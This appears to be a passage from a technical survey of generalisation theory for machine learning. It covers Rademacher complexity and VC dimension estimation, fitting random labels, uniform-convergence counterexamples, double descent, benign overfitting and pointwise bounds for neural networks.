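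Empirical Rademacher complexity is much harder to compute for linear classifiers with outputs of ±1. It requires finding the weights that match the most random signs, and Bartlett and colleagues note that minimising classification errors in this way is NP-hard. A small change in the weights usually leaves every label the same, so it doesn't show which direction would improve the match. Listing every possible labelling is practical only with a few inputs. With ten inputs, a constant term and 1,000 points in general position, there are about 5 × 10²³ labellings.

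If some linear classifier fits all the labels, linear programming finds one quickly. If none does, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard. That result concerns worst-case labels, so it does not prove that the random labels used in Rademacher complexity are equally hard to fit, but Bartlett and Mendelson also describe that search as hard for interesting classes. For several kinds of neural network, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists.

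Rademacher complexity is usually estimated by training a network on random labels and measuring the correlation it reaches. This gives only a lower estimate, because training may not find the function in the class that fits best. If training matches 70% of random yes/no labels, the highest correlation for that draw is at least 0.4, but it could be as high as 1. A generalisation bound needs an upper limit on the complexity, so a poor fit does not justify a small complexity term. A perfect fit settles the value for that draw, because the correlation cannot exceed 1. Large image classifiers fitted random labels perfectly in experiments published in 2017.

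Some classes allow an upper estimate instead. *Efficient Centrality Maximization with Rademacher Averages* (Pellegrina, 2023) presents an algorithm that looks for the most central set of k nodes in a large network. A set's centrality can be, for example, the share of shortest paths that pass through at least one of its nodes. Checking every path takes too long, so the algorithm samples paths, and its estimates have to be accurate for all sets of k nodes at once. Each set defines a function that is 1 for the paths it meets and 0 for the others. Finding the set whose function correlates best with random signs is hard because a path through two chosen nodes counts only once.

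The contraction lemma removes this obstacle. If z is the number of chosen nodes on a path, the function equals the smaller of z and 1, which never changes faster than z. Replacing it with z can therefore only increase the average of the highest correlation. Each node then contributes separately, so the best set consists of the nodes with the largest positive contributions, up to k of them. At comparable accuracy on large real networks, Pellegrina's algorithm was up to a hundred times faster than the previous best method, which makes a separate allowance for every possible set of k nodes.

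### Fitting a VC dimension to experiments

Vapnik and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the VC dimension by experiment in 1994. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, set out the procedure and add error bounds. For a chosen n, it has four steps:

1. Generate 2n labelled examples and split them into two halves.
2. Reverse the labels in one half and train the classifier on all 2n examples.
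3. Restore the correct labels and compute the difference between the error rates on the two halves.
4. Repeat this m times and average the differences.

A classifier that fits the partly reversed labels well must do well on one half and badly on the other under the correct labels. Training therefore looks for the largest difference between the halves. The whole procedure is repeated at several values of n, and the results are compared with a curve that depends on the dimension D. With r = n/D, the curve equals 1 for r below 1/2, and from there on it is

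(0.16·q/s) · (1 + √(1 + 1.2·s/q)), where q = ln(2r) + 1 and s = r − 0.149

Vapnik and colleagues found the constants 0.16 and 1.2 numerically. The estimate is the value of D whose curve fits the measured differences best.

| n | Difference for D = 10 | Difference for D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In simulations with linear classifiers, the method recovered the known value of d + 1. McDonald and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true dimension as the number of training runs grows, provided the curve gives the correct average difference. They also showed how to use the estimate in a VC bound by adding a safety margin to it. But their constants are so cautious that, for a class of dimension 10, the theorem requires more than 100 million training runs to guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence.

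The assumption about the curve is a more basic weakness, because the true difference depends on the input distribution as well as on D. If all the inputs are identical, for instance, each classifier gives them all the same label, so the experiment cannot distinguish a simple class from a rich one. The procedure also requires finding the best classifier for the partly reversed labels, which is the same NP-hard problem that arises in computing Rademacher complexity. A guarantee does not require estimating D. Bartlett and Mendelson give a risk bound that directly uses the *maximum discrepancy*, the largest difference between a function's averages on the two halves of a sample.

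Mpoudeu and Clarke consider the 1994 estimator too unstable because its curve does not follow the differences closely enough. Their version for regression divides the range of the loss into intervals and compares how many losses from each half fall into each interval. It also resamples the data an extra time to steady the estimate. In their tests, choosing models by the estimated dimension was competitive with AIC, BIC, ten-fold cross-validation and two relatives of the lasso, and rarely gave wildly wrong results.

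### Random-label heads

Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, measure how well a network can fit random labels while it trains on the real ones. They give each training image a fixed random label alongside its real one. An extra output layer, the *random-label head*, learns to predict the random labels from the network's last internal features, without affecting the rest of the network.

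One experiment used a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, with ten possible random labels. Guessing a random label would be right 10% of the time, but the network's heads predicted them with close to 100% accuracy. Their accuracy kept rising even after the network had fitted nearly all the real labels.

Part of this result may come from the heads. Becker and Risse used a separate head for each category, with only 500 training images per category. The network represents each image with 256 features, and a linear classifier with 256 features and a constant term can fit any yes/no labelling of 257 points in general position. A head could therefore fit many of its 500 random labels even if the network had memorised nothing.

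Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use one head for all categories and test for this effect. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet, which has over a million images. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels, while the network's accuracy on the real training labels was about 93%. When they froze the network at its random starting weights and trained only the head, the head could not fit the random labels, so the 70% depends on features that the network learned. Heads attached after the first layer scored close to 0%, and those in later layers scored much higher.

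Becker and colleagues treat the head's accuracy as a stand-in for Rademacher complexity, but the two can differ widely. Only the head is fitted to the random labels, so its accuracy can be far below what the whole network could achieve. The head's accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered it, although none of them changes the set of functions the network can represent.

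Both papers also penalised the network for features that let the head succeed. In the 2024 experiments, the penalty reduced memorisation but did not improve accuracy on new images. In the 2026 experiments, it raised the transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. Even a weak penalty lowered the convolutional network's test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

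## Do the measures predict how well trained neural networks generalise?

A complexity measure could be useful for trained networks if it gave an error bound better than guessing, or at least if it were larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. For large networks, neither the VC dimension nor the Rademacher complexity of the whole class meets either condition. Some measures that also depend on the trained weights or the labels are better at ranking networks by their generalisation gap, but not reliably.

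### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The table gives their results without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

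| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

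With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy, but their gaps between training and test accuracy ranged from 14 to 49 percentage points. Parameter counts do not explain this range, since the networks with the most and the fewest parameters had gaps of 48 and 49 points respectively.

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, with the same learning rates. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

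These results imply that the Rademacher complexity of the class is close to its maximum of 1. For yes/no labels, a perfect fit to one random labelling of 50,000 images would show with 95% confidence that the expected complexity is above 0.98. Zhang and colleagues used ten categories, but they expect the same for related yes/no problems. A complexity of 1 adds 100 percentage points to the training error, so the bound is vacuous.

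Sharper constants would not help, because neither the VC dimension nor the Rademacher complexity depends on the labels, so a bound based on them is the same for true and random labels. With random labels the generalisation gap is about 90 points. A valid bound must be at least that large for the true labels too, although the Inception network's actual gap with them was 14 points.

A network can fit arbitrary labels with far fewer than a million parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The network projects the inputs onto a line whose direction is chosen so that no two of them coincide. Each hidden unit switches on just before one of the projected points. We can then set the output weights from left to right, using each one to correct the value at its own unit's point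 without changing the values at earlier points. For 50,000 colour images of 28 × 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights.

Explicit regularisation does not restrict the class enough to prevent it from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of random labels without regularisation and 91.2% with dropout and weight decay. Trained on the true labels, it still classified 59.8% of test images correctly without regularisation, compared with 77.8% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay. One exception was the small AlexNet, which could not fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

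The VC bound is no better for networks of this size. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, roughly estimates the VC dimension of ResNet-50 at more than one billion, using the order WL log W, where W is the number of parameters (about 25 million) and L is the number of layers (50). If the parameters are 32-bit numbers, the dimension cannot exceed 800 million, but that is still more than 600 times the number of ImageNet training images. According to the same slides, norm bounds for realistic problems typically prove something like "the error rate is less than 17", or 1,700%.

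### Restricting the class to what training finds

Training never reaches most of the functions in the class, but the set it can reach is still very rich if it includes what training finds for every possible labelling, as the results with random labels show. To be useful, a measure restricted to reachable functions must therefore also depend on the true labels. Norm bounds are an attempt at this, since a network that fits true labels may need smaller weights than one that fits random labels.

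Nagarajan and Kolter found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43) as the sample size n grew, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and two well-known norm bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 and increased the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. These networks updated their weights on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

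They then proved that uniform convergence can fail even for the smallest class that could give a guarantee, which contains only the functions that training actually returns on typical samples. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts:

- The signal consists of a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
- The noise z consists of m independent normal coordinates with variance 32/m, so its squared length is about 32. The number m is much larger than n.

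Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, after which the weights are 2nu for the signal and Σ yᵢzᵢ for the noise. On a new input, the signal adds 2nu·2yu = 4y to the output. The noise adds a random amount of about 32√(n/m), which is close to 1 if m = 1,000n, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the weights already include that example's noise, which adds about 32y. This brings the output to about 36y, and the training error is zero.

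If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier's output on the new sample is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it gets every example wrong. But normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

Under uniform convergence, we can exclude a small share δ of all samples, but we must exclude the same samples for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, there are samples where neither the original nor its reversed version is excluded. The classifier trained on such a sample has a risk near 0 but misclassifies every point in the reversed sample. The largest difference between risk and empirical risk is therefore close to 1, even though every function in this class has a risk near 0.

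The usual norm bound fails here too. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so at a margin of 36 the complexity term is about 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label showed which sphere each input was on. The test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even with about 60,000 training points.

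Nagarajan and Kolter point out two limits of the proof. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far a function's error on the sample can be above or below its true risk. In the example, the classifier looks worse on the reversed sample than it really is, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out functions that look better than they are. A one-sided bound of that kind holds trivially for this class because every function in it has low risk, but knowing this already assumes what the bound is supposed to prove. Standard tools do not separate the two directions. Rademacher complexity, for example, stays the same if we reverse the sign of every function.

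Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that we can apply uniform convergence to a different function close to the learned one. For any such substitute g, the gap of the learned function f̂ splits into three parts:

R(f̂) − Remp(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − Remp(g)] + [Remp(g) − Remp(f̂)]

In the linear example, g could be the classifier without its noise weights. This classifier has only a few parameters, so uniform convergence controls the middle bracket, but the other two brackets need separate arguments. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this substitute and objected that a bound for g does not fully explain why f̂ generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only part of the result in such cases.

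### Ranking many networks

To test a measure, researchers train many networks with different settings and compute Kendall's rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap. The correlation is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. The VC dimension cannot rank most of these pairs, because networks with the same architecture have the same VC dimension.

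In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Two of the measures combined the size of the weights with *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two measures' scores as 0.360 and 0.398, which correspond to ordering about 68% and 70% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference. Dziugaite and colleagues published another large comparison in 2020. According to *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), these comparisons show that no single measure explains generalisation under all changes to training.

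Zhang and Louis also found that small changes to training can greatly change a measure while barely affecting the test error. One example is the *path norm* of a ReLU network. To compute it, we multiply the squared weights along each path from input to output, add up the products for all paths and take the square root. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on samples of 100 to 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000 for small samples.

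PAC-Bayes measures, which penalise a trained network for its distance from a probability distribution chosen in advance, were less sensitive to training settings. But one of the best-regarded gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

A different kind of PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly and came close to the actual errors. It depends on the probability P that a network with random weights fits all the training labels, and contains ln(1/P) where the finite-class bound has ln N. Unlike the VC dimension, P depends on the labels, so the bound rises as more of them are randomised. To compute P, Zhang and Louis approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a model with fixed features. The bound therefore cannot reflect the features a network learns or the way it was trained.

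Cheng and colleagues argue that the scores from 2019 were low partly because the measures combined sharpness and complexity into one number by a fixed formula. They measure the two separately and compare only pairs of networks in which one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity. On their account, that network should also have the smaller generalisation gap, and they count how often it does not. Of the 16 combinations of measures they tested, the best explained the gap well for many architectures, datasets and optimisers.

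Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness worked much better when measured with fairly large changes to the weights than with the curvature at a single point. The most robust measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which does not depend on how the weights represent the function. The length of the weight vector worked in some cases, such as gradient descent with weight decay. Some settings remained only partly explained. Counting wrong predictions also leaves out every pair of networks in which one is sharper and the other more complex, although the researchers also check their results with linear regression.

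Such measures may predict the generalisation gap less well when a network shows signs of overfitting. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports this association for the effective rank of the Fisher information matrix, computed from training data.

### Double descent

If complexity grows with the number of parameters, the test error should first fall and then rise as the model grows. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues reported that the error often peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. They called this *double descent* and found it in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

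Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the d inputs are independent standard normal variables and the labels contain noise with variance V. When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and we choose the shortest. Noise in the training labels then increases the expected squared error on new data by

V·d/(n − d − 1) for d < n − 1, and V·n/(d − n − 1) for d > n + 1

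For n = 100 and V = 1, this gives the following values.

| Inputs d | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near d = 100, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise, and doing so takes very large weights. With more inputs, small weights are enough. The VC dimension equals d throughout, so it doesn't predict the second fall. The total error does not necessarily fall as well, because the shortest weight vector that fits the data also misses, on average, a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of the true weights.

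*A U-turn on Double Descent* re-examines the experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression. For trees, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more trees. Increasing only the number of leaves gives either the classical curve or one that only falls, and adding trees only lowers the error. The peak appears where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier moves or removes it. The boosting experiment contains a similar switch.

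The switch is less visible in linear regression. Once the number of inputs d exceeds the number of training examples n, the minimum-norm exact fit equals ordinary least squares on n combinations of the original inputs, computed without using the labels. Adding inputs improves these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

The paper then replaces d with an effective number of parameters that also applies to new inputs. Every method it studies predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. The effective number is n times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)² over the inputs of interest. An exact fit has n effective parameters at the training inputs but can have far fewer at new ones. In the example above, the number is about 10,000 at d = 102 and only 11 at d = 1,000. The double descent curves in all three examples become more traditional U-shapes when test error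 is plotted against this number.

Part of this agreement follows from the definition, because noise adds exactly V/n times the effective number to the expected squared error if the weights sᵢ(x) do not depend on the labels. The effective number describes a fitted model at particular inputs, so it cannot bound the gap for a whole class. The paper does not cover deep networks, where double descent also occurs.

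### Benign overfitting

In *benign overfitting*, a function fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts almost as well as the best possible function. Bartlett and colleagues explain this by splitting the fitted function into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. The spiky part is large at the training inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else.

In linear regression, this depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed. Suppose n = 1,000, and the inputs have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.000001 in a million others. The low-variance parts of the inputs all have squared length close to 1 and are almost at right angles to each other. The shortest exact fit therefore behaves like ridge regression with penalty 1 in the ten main directions, and its coefficients in the low-variance directions fit the residuals from that ridge regression.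 On new inputs, noise of variance V adds about 0.01V to the squared error through the ten main directions and 0.001V through the others. With only 2,000 low-variance directions, the noise would add about V through them.

In general, the noise does little harm if there are few high-variance directions compared with n and the effective number of the others is large compared with n. The low-variance directions must also have little total variance, or the exact fit will miss too much of the true function. Bartlett and colleagues report that, for inputs with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, benign overfitting occurs only under conditions like these. They conjecture that trained deep networks split in a similar way, and Nagarajan and Kolter make a related conjecture.

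Benign overfitting is difficult to explain with any theory that bounds the gap between training error and risk. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, every function that fits the training data exactly has a gap of at least 10 points, however large the sample. A bound on the gap would have to be almost exact, since a bound of twice the true gap cannot show that the risk is close to the best possible. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) goes too far in concluding that such bounds would be vacuous, because a bound of 11% would still be informative.

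Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence over a fixed class is too imprecise for linear regression. If the class contains the minimum-norm exact fit with probability above 2/3, the bound stays above 1.5 times the lowest possible risk, even where the fit's actual risk approaches that level. Their solution is again to analyse a substitute, this time the minimum-norm exact fit to the same inputs with noise-free labels.

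In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Koehler, Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the class depend on the sample. They include only functions of limited norm that fit the sample exactly, and bound the risk of all of them at once. It no longer matters how badly these functions would do on another sample, so Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does not apply. For normally distributed inputs, the bound is sharp enough to prove that the risk of the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm approaches the lowest possible risk. The result also covers the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is the best evidence that a well-chosen restricted class can explain benign overfitting, but it concerns only linear regression.

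### Bounds for individual functions

Another option is to give each function its own complexity. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, start with a probability distribution π over the class, chosen before seeing the data. The complexity of f at resolution ε is ln(1/π(B)), where B is the set of functions whose losses are within ε of those of f. A function surrounded by many similar ones thus has low complexity. With high probability, every function's gap is at most a constant times

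ε + √( ln(1/π(B)) / n )

plus a small confidence term. We can choose the best ε separately for each function.

For fully connected networks, Li and Xu construct a suitable π and bound this complexity by what they call the *Riemannian Dimension*. Roughly, each layer contributes the sum of its input and output widths, multiplied by the number of directions in which its incoming features vary enough to matter. In the widest network they trained, later layers used only 12 to 22 of their 4,096 feature dimensions.

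The next table shows some of their results. The first three networks are fully connected, differ in hidden width and were trained on MNIST. The others were trained on CIFAR-10. The VC figures are estimates that omit constants.

| Network | Parameters | VC dimension | Riemannian Dimension | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 6.0 million | 930 million | 64.3 million | 2.05 |
| Width 512 | 8.4 million | 1.3 billion | 53.2 million | 1.86 |
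| Width 4,096 | 115 million | 21.3 billion | 48.0 million | 2.10 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 67 million | 8.8 million | 7.52 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 193 million | 10.0 million | 6.95 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 5.76 |

The VC dimension grows with the size of the network, while the Riemannian Dimension mostly falls. For the ResNets, this fall roughly matches the smaller generalisation gap of the deeper networks, although the theory covers only fully connected networks. On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension falls steadily as width increases, but the gap shows no clear trend, so the measure does not predict it.

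The values are also much too large for a useful guarantee. With 50,000 training images, √(dimension/n) is 7.2 for ResNet-110, so the bound would exceed 700% even without constants. For the MNIST networks, √(dimension/n) is at least 28. The Riemannian Dimension exceeds the parameter count in 12 of the 13 networks Li and Xu report. Computing the bound from the training data alone requires the observed features to represent the feature directions of the whole population well enough, and Li and Xu leave open when they do.

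Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also applies to bounds that give each function its own value, if those bounds hold in both directions. Li and Xu state their bound in one direction, but replacing every loss ℓ by 1 − ℓ leaves the distances between functions unchanged, so the bound also holds in the other direction. In the linear example, reversing the noise does not change the eigenvalues that determine the Riemannian Dimension, so the bound is the same for the original and reversed samples. The bound must allow a difference close to 1 on the reversed sample, so it is vacuous on the original as well.

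### Simple classes and simple functions

Many explanations of why models that fit their training data exactly can still generalise say that training prefers simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this seems plausible because of the classical theorems, which are about simple classes of functions rather than simple individual functions. A class can have a low VC dimension, and therefore the same guarantee, even if each of its functions is complicated. The simplicity of an individual function also depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to good generalisation, so they conclude that an appeal to simplicity amounts to an assumption about the world.

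Experiments support their caution. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, choosing the solution of smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms belong to different sets of features, so they can't be meaningfully compared without also comparing the sizes of the feature vectors.

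The choice of a function within the class can matter more than the class itself. Raginsky and Recht prove a bound for the smallest-norm exact fit in a kernel class, and they also prove that some exact fits of larger norm have errors on new data that grow with the square of their distance from the smallest-norm fit. All these functions belong to the same class and fit the same data, so a low error depends on the rule that selects the function.

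Pointwise bounds offer a partial answer to Sterkenburg and colleagues because they do connect a property of an individual function to its gap. In the simplest version, we give each function in a finite class a weight π(f) before seeing the data, with all weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

R(f) ≤ Remp(f) + √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 4.3 percentage points for a function of weight 1/2 and 34 points for one of weight 10^(−100). If we call functions of high weight simple, the theorem gives simple functions smaller penalties. But at most a million functions can have a weight of one in a million or more, so the simple functions again form a small class. This approach is structural risk minimisation with one function in each class.

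The theorem holds for any choice of weights, but the guarantee is useful only if some function with a high weight fits the data. The UBC slides show how much such a choice can matter, using noisy points from a cubic curve. The example uses the polynomial of degree 1,000 with the smallest coefficients among those that pass through all the points. This polynomial predicts tolerably well if the coefficients multiply Legendre polynomials, a standard set of orthogonal polynomials, but terribly if they multiply the powers 1, x, x² and so on, although the class, the data and the training error are the same.
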